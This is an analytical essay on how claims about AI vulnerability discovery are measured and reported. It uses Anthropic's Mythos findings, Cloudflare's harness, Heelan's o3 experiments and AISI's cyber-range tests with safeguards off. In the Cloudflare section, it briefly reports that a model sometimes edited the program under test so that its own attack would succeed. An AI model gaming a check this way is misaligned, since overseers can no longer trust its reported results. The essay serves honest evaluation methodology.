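Anthropic has had to correct its totals for double counting. According to its notes on the November update, the totals for all reports, direct reports and acknowledgements fell after October, mainly because many reported findings turned out to duplicate other Anthropic findings.

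Outsiders had also found some of the flaws first. Garrity (2026), writing for the security firm VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the public ledger behind the dashboard. By September it contained 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Garrity's earlier post, *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026), mentions a flaw in the cryptography library OpenSSL that another company, AISLE, had found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it. Duplicate findings will probably become more common while thousands of candidates wait for review and other teams run similar models over the same code. A team can guard against reporting them by searching the CVE catalogue, the project's bug tracker and its latest code just before it reports each flaw.

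Garrity also questioned the true-positive rate, then 91.4%, because the ledger listed 247 withdrawn or duplicate findings and only 202 fixed ones. Those counts do not really support his doubt, because a withdrawn finding can be real. Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and enters the finding again, and it counts already-known bugs as true positives. The withdrawals are a better reason to doubt that every true positive is new.

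### From the reviewed findings to the rest

The 94.2% figure covers the 6,376 reviewed findings. It applies to the other 31,590 only if the reviewed findings were typical, and they probably were not, because Anthropic gives priority to findings of high or critical severity.

The May figures show how strong this preference was. Outside firms had by then reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 candidates, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Anthropic reported in its update that Mythos had rated 1,752 of the reviewed findings high or critical. Findings with those ratings made up about nine tenths of the reviews but only 27% of the candidates. Echo, a software supply chain company that analysed the figures, cautioned that the true-positive rate might describe only the best candidates.

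Simple arithmetic shows how much the review leaves open. Suppose that every unreviewed candidate is false. The valid share of all candidates is then

$$\frac{6{,}009}{37{,}966} = 15.8\%$$

Now suppose that every unreviewed candidate is valid, so that the only false ones are the 367 that the firms rejected. The share becomes

$$\frac{37{,}966 - 367}{37{,}966} = 99.0\%$$

The true share of valid candidates is very unlikely to be at either end of the range, but the review alone does not show where in between it falls. If half of the unreviewed candidates were valid, for instance, the overall share would be 57%.

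The same arithmetic applies to a forecast in Anthropic's May update. Mythos had rated 6,202 findings high or critical. Reviewers checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as valid and high or critical. Anthropic applied this rate to the whole group and concluded that Mythos was on track to have surfaced nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. Without an assumption about the unreviewed findings, the number could have been anywhere from 1,094 to 5,544. The forecast is more reasonable than applying 94.2% to all candidates, because it stays within one severity group, but it still depends on the reviewed findings being typical of that group.

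A random sample would narrow the range cheaply. A computer draws, say, 400 of the 31,590 unreviewed candidates, and a firm reviews every one of them, including those that look hopeless. If a share $\hat q$ of the $n$ sampled findings proves valid, the 95% confidence interval for all the unreviewed candidates is approximately

$$\hat q \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n}}$$

Suppose the firm confirms 280 of the 400, or 70%. The interval for the unreviewed candidates runs from 65.5% to 74.5%. Adding back the findings that the firms have already reviewed gives an estimate of 74% for all candidates, with an interval from about 70% to 78%. The range has shrunk from 83 percentage points to fewer than eight, for about 6% of the number of reviews the firms have already done. (The 70% is invented. Whatever the result, a sample of 400 gives a margin of at most five points for the unreviewed group,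 and a sample of 200 gives at most seven.)

The reviewers could also record whether each sampled finding was new and whether the maintainers accepted it as a vulnerability. The curl batch suggests this would be worthwhile. Claude had rated 44 of the 45 curl findings as low severity, and in May about three quarters of all candidates had a medium or low rating. If other projects judge such findings as curl did, most of the unreviewed candidates could be real bugs and few of them vulnerabilities. One project isn't enough to establish that, so a sample is needed.

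### Severity

A model's severity ratings need an independent check as much as its findings do. Echo compared Mythos's ratings with independent scores and the maintainers' assessments for 27 early findings with CVE records. Help Net Security reports that 14 of the ratings did not match and that Mythos had rated 13 of those flaws too high. It had rated eight flaws critical, and only one kept that rating.

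One of the downgraded flaws was in Temporal, a system for running long tasks across many computers. Mythos rated it critical because an attacker could control other users' workflows. The maintainers rated it low, at 2.3 out of 10, because the attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. A model that reads only source code can easily miss a condition like that.

Twenty-seven findings is a very small sample, and they were among the first to receive CVE records, so they may not be typical. Anthropic's dashboard has a larger comparison, covering 1,868 findings that both Claude and an outside firm rated.

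| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude and the firms gave the same severity rating to 88% of the findings. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the firms rated 65% of the findings high, so a model that always answered "high" would have matched them 65% of the time. The firms agreed least often with Claude's critical ratings, which maintainers would treat as most urgent, and kept only 170 of 302 (56%). But Claude rarely missed a flaw that the firms considered critical, and had given that rating to 170 of their 189.

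Maintainers are stricter still. Among the ledger entries that had both ratings in September, Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. The difference between these comparisons may come partly from which findings were chosen, but maintainers may also be able to rule out more attacks because they know how their software is used. Maintainers are therefore the best source for a severity claim, followed by an outside firm.

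Publishing the reasons for a rating would also help. Garrity complained that the ledger omitted the details behind each score under CVSS, the usual scoring system, which is based on factors such as whether an attacker needs an account. With those details, a reader could see which assumption had made Claude's rating too high.

### Reports of few false positives

Other users have been much happier with the accuracy of Mythos than the curl team was. Mozilla's total of 271 Firefox vulnerabilities is a count of flaws it fixed, so it comes from the most demanding stage. The best-known favourable report is about Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic infrastructure. According to Anthropic's May update, Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team considers the false-positive rate better than that of human testers.

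That statement gives no rate for either Mythos or the human testers. Cloudflare's account of its tests, published four days earlier, doesn't give one either. Cloudflare reports that Mythos produced fewer hedged findings than other models and gave clearer steps for reproducing them, so staff needed less work to decide whether to fix or dismiss each one. It also says that it deliberately set up its system to over-report, and that projects in languages such as C and C++ produced more false positives. curl is written in C, which may explain some of the contrast. Cloudflare was also scanning its own code and could check findings against how it runs that code.

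Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (June 2026) reports the number of findings at each stage. It starts with 20,799 raw candidates, of which about 12,057 (58%) passed validation. Findings from a second scanning system brought the total to 13,841. Cloudflare then removed 5,442 duplicates (39%) and set aside 1,154 findings that belonged to another codebase or posed little risk. That left 7,245 for its engineers to act on.

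These figures are useful, but they don't establish the low false-positive rate in Anthropic's update. The second system's findings were added halfway through, so dividing 7,245 by 20,799 does not give the share of the original candidates that survived. Cloudflare also swaps models in and out of the system, so the results can't be attributed to Mythos alone.

More importantly, models did most of the checking. One model looked for flaws and another judged its findings, while ordinary code verified details such as whether the cited files existed. Cloudflare also required a working test for every confirmed finding and ran it against the original code, because a model would sometimes edit the program to make its own attack succeed. This process filters findings much better than letting a model judge its own. Even so, readers should treat the 7,245 as candidates that passed a demanding automated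 check until people have confirmed them. Cloudflare does not say how many its engineers later rejected.

Cloudflare does well to state what its counts leave out. It claims no false-negative rate because nobody has a list of every real bug in a codebase. A single run of its early system found only about half the bugs that several runs found together, and repeated runs of its later system still find new bugs.

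## Describing the model, the scaffold and the effort spent

The number of flaws a team finds depends partly on how hard it searches, as Cloudflare's repeated runs showed. To interpret a count, readers therefore need to know how many runs produced it, which model the team used and what help the model had.

Mikaël Barbero, head of security at the Eclipse Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, has proposed what bug reporters should tell maintainers. Maintainers have traditionally asked for the steps that reproduce a bug. Barbero considers these still useful but not enough when a model searched for the bug, because the finished report is only the model's summary and can obscure its failed attempts. He wants the reporter to add the prompt (the instructions given to the model), the model's name and version, how much context it received, which version of the software it examined,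 which tools it could use, and how many runs and retries it needed. He also wants the reporter to say whether anyone verified the finding independently of the model's reasoning.

Barbero calls the prompt "part of the evidence". It shows the maintainer whether someone asked for flaws an attacker could use, or for anything alarming enough to earn a bounty.

His list is meant for maintainers, who mainly have to decide whether a report deserves their time. A reader judging a claim of uplift needs several more items. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) includes some of them, such as the model's settings and any negative results, in the minimum reporting protocol it proposes for research papers. The table combines the two lists and adds safeguards, training cutoff, cost and human hours.

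| Item | What to state | What a reader cannot judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact version, dates of use, sampling and reasoning settings, token limit | Which system produced the result |
| Safeguards | Whether the model's refusals and filters were on | Whether an ordinary customer could get the result |
| Scaffold and tools | Tools, internet access, number of copies, rules for retrying | Whether the credit belongs to the model or to the software around it |
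| Prompts | The full text, or the reason for withholding it | Whether the request was open or pointed towards the answer |
| Code and hints | Which files the model saw and what it was told about them | How much of the search people had already done |
| Target | Release or commit, build options, any defences removed | Whether the flaw affects software that people use |
| Training cutoff | The date when the training data ends | Whether the model could have remembered the flaw |
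| Runs | Every run, including failures and abandoned runs | Whether success was typical or lucky |
| Cost | Total tokens or money for all those runs | What it would cost to do the same again |
| Human hours | Time spent preparing, steering and checking | Whether the AI saved work or moved it elsewhere |

### The model and what it was given

A model's name alone rarely identifies the exact version used, because companies update models without renaming them and sometimes mention the change only in a changelog. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models from leading security and software engineering conferences. Every paper had at least one of nine methodological faults, and more than a fifth did not make clear exactly which model they used. The papers discussed only 15.7% of their faults. In their own experiments, Evertz and colleagues found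 that switching to a different snapshot (a fixed version of a model) or to a more compressed copy significantly changed the model's accuracy. They recommend stating the exact snapshot or, for a commercial service, the endpoint version or date of access.

The scaffold can matter a lot, though apparently less for the strongest models. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran four models over the code of one real product. Each model worked first from a bare request to look for vulnerabilities, then from a detailed prompt and a map of how the program's functions call one another. The prompt and map raised the severity-weighted yield by 86% for a small open model, 36% for a mid-tier one and 20% for a strong but inexpensive one. For GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, the gain was 2%, within the normal variation between runs.

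A claim that a small model can match a large one therefore needs an especially full description of the scaffold. But the experiment's percentages come from a single codebase, although the gains also appeared on part of CyberGym, a benchmark built from known flaws. The percentages also combine the effects of the prompt and the map. In a separate comparison, the detailed prompt without the map improved all four models. Because the study varied only what the models were shown, it doesn't show how well a strong model would do without the ability to run and debug the program, which Mythos had in Anthropic's scaffold.

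People can also help a model by choosing what it reads. Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, gives an unusually open account of this. He had found a flaw by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and wanted to see whether OpenAI's o3 could find it too. He used no scaffold or tools, but he told o3 which class of bug to look for, explained how ksmbd works and what an attacker could do to it, and supplied about 3,300 lines of code that contained the flaw.

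Heelan tried to choose the code as an automatic tool might, taking one command and every function it called, down to a fixed depth. But he set the depth at three because the known flaw required it, and a tool searching for unknown flaws would have no such guide. This doesn't invalidate his test. He disclosed the choice and published the prompts, so readers can see that he measured how well o3 spots a flaw in well-chosen code, which is easier than finding one somewhere in Linux.

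Anthropic's search for bugs in OpenBSD was much more open-ended. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos had the whole program and ranked the files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. But they only summarize the one-paragraph prompt, saying that it "essentially amounts to" a request to find a vulnerability. That summary is probably fair, but small changes in wording can have large effects on a model's output, and they could easily have quoted the prompt in full.

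The training cutoff matters most when the flaw is already public. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos to write exploits for known Linux flaws, in a few cases it referred to walkthroughs others had published. The researchers disclosed this in a footnote and treated those exploits as supplementary evidence. Even partial exposure to test data can inflate a score. When Evertz and colleagues mixed 20% of the test data into a model's training data, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.08 to 0.11.

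Finding a previously unknown flaw removes most of this problem, though Carlini and colleagues argue that it removes all of it. Galea Curmi and Wilde are more cautious about their own target. Its flaws were not public when they scanned it, but its source code was, and they accept that a model may have seen the code or related defects in training. A cutoff date is also little help if the model can search the web, so a report should state the cutoff date and web access together. Anthropic's container had no internet connection.

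Researchers can easily lose the exact version of the target they tested, although it is easy to record at the time. Galea Curmi and Wilde fixed theirs to a single commit, a saved state of the code that anyone can retrieve later. Heelan deleted the file of code he had given to o3 and had to regenerate it before publishing. He believed the new file was effectively identical but had not rerun the experiment, and he warned readers that their results might differ.

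### Failed runs and the cost of a success

Heelan ran the same request 100 times. o3 found the flaw in 8 runs, reported no bug in 66 and raised 28 false alarms. (These add up to 102, so either one figure is off or some runs were counted twice.) He then gave o3 the code for every command, about 12,000 lines, and ran that request 100 times. o3 found the known flaw once. In the output of the other runs, he noticed a report of a similar flaw he had not known about, which became CVE-2025-37899.

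"o3 can find this flaw" is true of both experiments, but the failures show how different they were. Suppose each run costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The searcher always pays for one run. With probability $1-p$ it fails, and the searcher is back at the start. The expected number of runs, $E$, therefore satisfies

$$E = 1 + (1-p)E, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E = \frac{1}{p}$$

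and the expected cost of one success is

$$C = \frac{c}{p}$$

Heelan gives no price in dollars, but he does give the size of the input in tokens, the fragments of text that companies charge for. The smaller input was about 27,000 tokens and the larger about 100,000. The expected cost of finding the known flaw, in input tokens, was

$$\frac{27{,}000}{0.08} = 337{,}500 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{100{,}000}{0.01} = 10{,}000{,}000$$

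Finding it in the larger body of code was about 30 times as expensive, partly because each run read more and mostly because so many more runs failed. (The tokens that o3 generated would add to both totals.)

That factor of 30 is very rough because it is based on one success. With one success in 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 0.2% to 5.4%, so a searcher might need anywhere from about 20 runs to more than 500. Teams should therefore publish the number of successes and the number of runs, not only the rate.

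The same caution applies to comparisons between models. Heelan also tried two of Anthropic's models on the smaller input. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. He read this as a two- to threefold improvement of o3 over Sonnet 3.7. He may well be right, but two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. Sonnet 3.5 may also be able to find the flaw despite its score of zero, since a model with a 3% success rate would miss it in all 100 runs about one time in 20.

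Luck plays an even larger part when each model is run only once. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran each of their configurations twice. An average run found between 68% and 91% of the security flaws that the two runs found together, depending on the model. A flaw that a model missed in a single run might well have turned up in the next.

False alarms add a cost that $c/p$ leaves out, because somebody has to read them. If a share $r$ of the runs produce a report, and checking a report costs $h$, the expected cost of a success becomes

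$$C = \frac{c + rh}{p}$$

In Heelan's smaller experiment, 36 reports contained 8 hits, and $r$ was about 0.36. If an expert spends half an hour on each report at $100 an hour, checking adds $225 to the cost of each hit, whatever the model costs. In the larger experiment, Heelan put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used AI to look for weaknesses in one of its own computing environments. One model found a serious chain of weaknesses for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens. But the institute needed its most experienced engineers to separate the important reports from the noise. Having a model analyse source code was easy to set up, yet took more human time than the other approaches. Reporting only the token bill would have left out the engineers' time, which was the most expensive part of the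 work.

Anthropic's account similarly lacks the breakdown of hours that a reader would need to estimate the labour involved. Carlini and colleagues report that one of the Linux exploits took Mythos under a day and cost less than $2,000. They also say that they spent several days verifying and writing up that exploit and one other. This work was done to explain the exploits to the public, so not all of it should count as time spent producing them.

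Their OpenBSD figures are better. As described earlier, the thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total, or less than $20 each on average, and the run that found the 27-year-old bug cost under $50. If finding that bug is the only success, then $p$ is one in a thousand and the expected cost is

$$\frac{\$20}{1/1000} = \$20{,}000$$

which is simply the whole bill. This is 400 times the cost of the successful run. But the search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 altogether (the exact number is not public), the average would be $500 per finding. All three figures are correct answers to different questions. The first is what a buyer would pay to look for one very serious flaw in OpenBSD, and the last is what they would pay for a typical finding, many of which are presumably minor. The $50 is what they would pay if they already knew which run to start.

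Even the $20,000 is only a loose guide to the cost of a second search. The formula assumes that every run has the same chance of success. That was true of Heelan's experiment because he repeated one request, but Anthropic pointed its runs at different files. Most of the thousand runs may have had no chance of finding this bug because they were assigned other files, while a run on the right file may have had quite a good chance. To estimate that chance, a reader would need to know how many runs examined that file and how many of those succeeded.

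A team should also report searches that failed completely. Carlini and colleagues did this for Linux. Mythos found several kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any into a working remote exploit, which they attribute to the kernel's layers of defence. That negative result is more useful to someone defending Linux servers than another success would be, and it makes the successes in the same post more credible.

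AISI reports effort particularly clearly in its account of The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI gives the number of runs for each model and marks 10 million tokens as the point after which some models had fewer runs. This shows readers how much effort each model was allowed and how far the failed attempts got.

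### The conditions of a test

A success rate applies only to the task that was tested, and a short summary can easily make that task sound harder than it was. Anthropic's best-known exploit result is an example. Carlini and colleagues report in their main text that Mythos developed working Firefox exploits 181 times, while Opus 4.6 did so twice in several hundred attempts.

Help Net Security reports that Anthropic gave each model five attempts to exploit each of 50 known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Mythos succeeded in 181 of the 250 trials, or 72.4%, and gained partial control in 29 more. Every trial started from a crash that someone had already found, so the test measured exploitation, not discovery. The test program also lacked Firefox's sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer.

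The result does not mean that Mythos could take over a visitor's computer 72.4% of the time, because an attacker would also have to escape the sandbox. Carlini and colleagues describe other cases in which Mythos did escape a browser's sandbox, but they give no success rate for them. The 72.4% is also the share of attempts that succeeded, not the share of flaws exploited. Mythos made five attempts at each of the 50 flaws, so its 181 successes could have come from as few as 37 flaws or from all 50. A count of flaws exploited at least once would have shown how many.

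The comparison with Opus 4.6 holds despite these qualifications, because both models faced the same simplified task and the gap is far too large to be luck. However, the conditions limit any conclusions about real browsers. Anthropic disclosed the missing sandbox, but in a footnote. A condition that changes the meaning of a number belongs in the same sentence as the number, because people who quote the number will seldom copy the footnote.

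AISI's latest test shows how this can be done. On 1 December 2026 it published results for Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states near the top that two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, and that the institute had disabled their cyber safeguards. It adds that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as they are for the public. One of the two sentences in the abstract of the full report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), gives the same warning.

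The attack was also easier because no security team was watching the network and an error in the setup gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. It was harder in one respect, because the institute had reviewed Zero Energy's security and left no deliberate way in, whereas the designers of earlier ranges had planted a route for the model to find.

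Given these details, the test is strong evidence that the models can find their own way through a well-designed network when nobody intervenes. It provides much less evidence about attacks on a company whose staff respond to alarms, and almost none about what a customer could do with the public version. The effect of the setup error is the hardest to judge, because only a repeat without the error would show how much it helped the models. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt, so if it had the same extra access, that access was not enough by itself.

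The phrase "every completed run" excludes one run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). A report can legitimately leave out a run for that reason if it says so. Without that disclosure, a team could drop any run that was going badly and blame the equipment.

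Some of the coverage focused on the most impressive run. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a time that only the quickest run achieved, although the article's summary mentions that the safeguards were off. Thesis9 reports that this run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Every run by GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded, so $p$ was 1 in this sample and the expected cost of a success is the average cost of a run. Using the cost of the cheapest run is still wrong, though the error is far smaller than it would be for OpenBSD.

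### Trade secrets and changing models

Companies may object that their prompts and scaffolds are trade secrets, but Barbero writes that reporters should not treat such information as a "proprietary magic trick". He is right about most of the list, because the model version, safeguards, target, training cutoff, runs, cost and human hours reveal almost nothing that a competitor could copy. Anthropic's scaffold was also simple enough for its researchers to describe in a few paragraphs.

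The objection is stronger for a company whose product is the scaffold, but it can still name the kinds of tools the model had and say what hints people gave it without publishing the code. It can also send the full prompt privately to the maintainers who have to judge the report. As a workable compromise, Galea Curmi and Wilde printed their study's minimal prompt word for word, showed a redacted outline of the extra context, and gave the product a code name because its flaws were still being disclosed.

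A company that withholds its scaffold should, however, make a narrower claim. It can say that its product found a flaw, but it has no basis for asking outsiders to credit the underlying model, because they cannot separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

Another objection is that these details are pointless because commercial models keep changing, so someone who repeats the work next year will get a different result even with the same prompt. *vEcho* (2026), which describes a vulnerability-finding tool that runs on a commercial OpenAI model, concedes that exact reproduction is difficult for this reason. Its developers used one fixed version of the model and promised to release their code, but OpenAI could still alter or retire the model.

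This is a good reason not to expect identical output, but a reader can still interpret Heelan's 8 hits in 100 runs without repeating the runs. The reader can also check the flaw without a model, by running the proof of concept on the recorded version of the software.

Outsiders can approximately reproduce a success rate while the model remains available. If o3's true rate on Heelan's task is 8%, another 100 runs will nearly always give between 3 and 14 hits. Five hits would be consistent with his result, and 30 would suggest that the model or the input had changed. Once the model is gone, outsiders have to rely on the records of the original runs, which is a reason to keep them.

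Those records and any code also have to be usable. *Revisiting Vul-RAG* (2026) cites a review of 85 studies from 2024 that centred on language models. Only 18 had supplied their research materials, and only five of those sets were complete and would run. A team can guard against this by asking a colleague outside the project to run the package on a clean machine before publication.

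## Stating what the AI did and what people did

Even when a team fully describes its model, scaffold and effort, readers may still not know who did which part of the work. Scientific journals have long had a similar problem with human teams, because a list of authors doesn't show what each one did.

### From authors to contributors

Medical journals began by defining who counts as an author. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must have done all of the following:

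1. contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data
2. drafted the paper or reviewed it critically
3. approved the final version
4. agreed to be accountable for the whole work, so that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity

These criteria exclude people who only lent their name to a paper, but a reader still can't tell whether the third of nine authors designed the study or ran the statistics. The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* also notes that the criteria are "not always practical" now that papers draw on many disciplines and on paid writers.

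In 1997 Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed that journals replace authors with contributors. Each paper would list what each person had done, and one or more guarantors would vouch for the whole paper. Journals kept authorship, but many added contributor statements. These statements now usually use CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, which has 14 roles: conceptualisation, methodology, software, validation, formal analysis, investigation, resources, data curation, writing the draft, reviewing and editing it, visualisation, supervision, project administration and funding acquisition.

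ICMJE says that contributor statements remove much of the ambiguity about who did what, but don't settle how much a person must contribute to be an author. This gap matters less for a claim of AI uplift, where the reader wants to know what happened rather than who deserves credit.

Contributor statements are self-reports, and they are not very reliable. In a 2007 study, Ilakovac and colleagues asked authors at the *Croatian Medical Journal* to describe their contributions to the same paper twice, and the two answers often differed. This can happen without anyone lying, because people forget and interpret a word like "design" differently from one month to the next.

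Some researchers listed ChatGPT as an author in its early days, until new guidelines ended the practice. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* gives the usual reason, that a chatbot cannot be responsible for the accuracy and integrity of the work. Authors must describe how they used AI in both the cover letter and the paper, and a journal may treat failure to disclose as misconduct.

Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, would exempt help with writing from mandatory disclosure. In security, that exemption makes sense for grammar, since a maintainer doesn't need to know that a model tidied the English, but not for a sentence the model wrote about what an attacker could do, because that sentence is part of the finding.

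### AI use that nobody declares

The mathematician Hendrik De Bie opened all 152 new preprints in two branches of mathematics during one week in September to count how many declared their use of AI (*On AI statements in mathematics papers*, 2026).

| Statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
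| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |

De Bie thinks that 34.9% probably understates the real use. His data can't show by how much, because a paper without a statement may come from someone who used no AI or from someone who used it heavily. If none of the 85 silent papers used AI for the mathematics, the true share is 34.9%. If all of them did, it is

$$\frac{53+85}{152} = 90.8\%$$

and even this range assumes that every statement is honest. De Bie therefore asks authors who used no AI to write that down. He emailed the authors of all the papers and had 33 replies by the time he published. Several promised to add a statement, while some refused to name the model they had used.

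He also sensibly advises authors to name the models, the section or theorem each one helped with, and whether it was used for exploration, proof or review. "Proofreading" is too vague, because it could mean checking a proof or checking its grammar. Authors should also disclose money or priority access from an AI company. In security, this would apply to the firms that received early access to Mythos and credits to use it.

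In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences should require detailed statements of AI use, and he attaches one to his own essay. He used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples of computer use in mathematics, search for legal precedents, recall words when he knew only their definitions, and help with the bibliography. He wrote all the text himself. His two-sentence statement is far more useful than "the author used AI tools".

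Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would likewise organise disclosure by function, such as literature search, finding counterexamples, repairing a proof or drafting. Guo would normally leave the product's name out of the public statement to avoid advertising it, but that would not work for a claim that a particular model found a flaw. Guo also wants to judge a paper's human merit by subtracting whatever standard AI tools could have done, even if a person did it by hand. That rule may suit decisions about credit, but a contribution statement can't follow it because the statement has to record who did the work.

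### Three conventions in mathematics

Mathematicians and AI companies spent much of 2026 disagreeing about whose name belongs on a proof that a model produced.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) holds that credit and responsibility belong to humans, not to automated systems. It says papers should have a section that discloses the tools and computing resources used. It also warns that companies which announce results in press releases tend to overemphasise the tools and undervalue the earlier human work behind them. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration.

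In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can recur among points in a plane, and the paper lists only "OpenAI" as its author. According to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a blog post had named the staff who prompted the model and checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result and that it was wrong to single out the people at the end of the process. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* argues that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI "would misrepresent" how it came about.

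*Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The attempt failed but led to an improved bound on a related problem. Anthropic lists the resulting documents as "Claude's paper" and "Claude's formalization", separately from a note by its own staff.

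Michael Harris, who helped write the declaration, answered OpenAI in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*. He regards the declaration's position on authorship as a political choice, not a consequence of the word's meaning. He also quotes the rules of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major computer science publisher, which require every author to be an identifiable human and do not allow collective authorship. Neither "OpenAI" nor "Claude" could therefore be listed as an author in an ACM journal.

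The disagreement is mostly about whether credit and responsibility can be separated. OpenAI accepts responsibility for the correctness of its ten proofs but credits its model with the mathematical arguments. One reader of Harris's post replied that whoever takes the blame for a work should also get the credit. Another would allow a model as a co-author, since the human authors already answer for everything in the paper.

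A security team doesn't have to settle this before reporting its work. OpenAI's announcement is quite informative about who did what, whatever one thinks of its byline. The model generated the arguments and wrote the computer-checked versions, and people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. The announcement doesn't explain how the company chose these ten problems or how many others the model failed to solve. In Anthropic's case, a reader who saw only "Claude's paper" would not learn that a person set the task or that the model reached its result after "some encouraging prompts", which may have mattered a good deal.

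### A contribution statement for a security finding

CRediT's contributor roles are too general for security research. "Investigation" would cover both guessing where a flaw might be and proving that it exists, and no role covers rating its severity. A more useful statement divides the work into eight stages and records what people did, what the AI did and who could have stopped it at each stage.

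Approving a step is a different contribution from carrying it out. A person who rejects most of a model's candidate findings has shaped the result, even if the model wrote the entire final report.

The table shows a statement for an invented finding. Ana and Ben, two researchers, used a model to search an image-processing library and found a flaw that crashes it.

| Stage | What people did | What the AI did | Who could have stopped it |
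|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Ana picked the library | Suggested eight libraries | Ana |
| Building the scaffold | Ben wrote it in 12 hours | Wrote two of the tools, which Ben corrected | Ben |
| Forming the hypothesis | Ana asked for memory errors and gave no other hint | Reported 19 candidates in 300 runs, including this one | Nobody during a run; Ana between runs |
| Proof of concept | Ana fixed the build settings after two failures | Wrote the input that crashes the library | Ana |
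| Confirmation | Ben reproduced the crash on a clean machine and rejected 14 other candidates, in 6 hours | Nothing | Ben |
| Severity | The maintainers rated the flaw medium | Proposed a high rating | The maintainers |
| Report | Ana rewrote the draft and removed two false statements | Wrote the first draft | Ana |
| Fix | A maintainer wrote the patch | Proposed a patch that the maintainer rejected | The maintainers |

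Ana and Ben can fairly announce that a model found the flaw in a library they had chosen and that people confirmed it, but not that AI "autonomously found and fixed" it.

If people did nothing at a stage, or nobody could have intervened, the statement should include this explicitly, because an empty cell could also mean that the authors forgot to fill it in. For the same reason, De Bie wants authors to declare it when they have used no AI.

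The statement should also give the number of times someone used their power to stop the work. Ben rejected 14 of 19 candidates, so his check filtered out most of them. If he had rejected none, the model might have been very accurate or Ben might have been approving everything without careful review, and readers would need to know how he checked to tell which.

A team that finds many flaws can describe the target and the scaffold once for the whole campaign, and complete the other rows for each finding. It should fill in the table while it works, because authors in the Croatian study could not describe their contributions consistently afterwards. One named person should answer for the whole statement, like Rennie's guarantor. Transcripts can later show whether the statement is accurate. A single grade, such as one on the AI involvement scale in the vulnerability catalogue GCVE, is easier to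 search but can't replace the eight rows.

### AISLE and the twelve OpenSSL flaws

On 27 January 2026 OpenSSL published fixes for twelve flaws in its cryptography library. The security company AISLE had reported all twelve, and people have since described its work in several ways.

AISLE wrote on its blog that its "autonomous analyzer" had found the OpenSSL vulnerabilities. The headline of the press release by AISLE (2026) credits the company's researchers, "using AI-driven discovery". Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes a third account, that AISLE's AI system is "responsible for the original discovery of all twelve". OpenSSL's own list, *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, names only people as the finders and doesn't mention AI.

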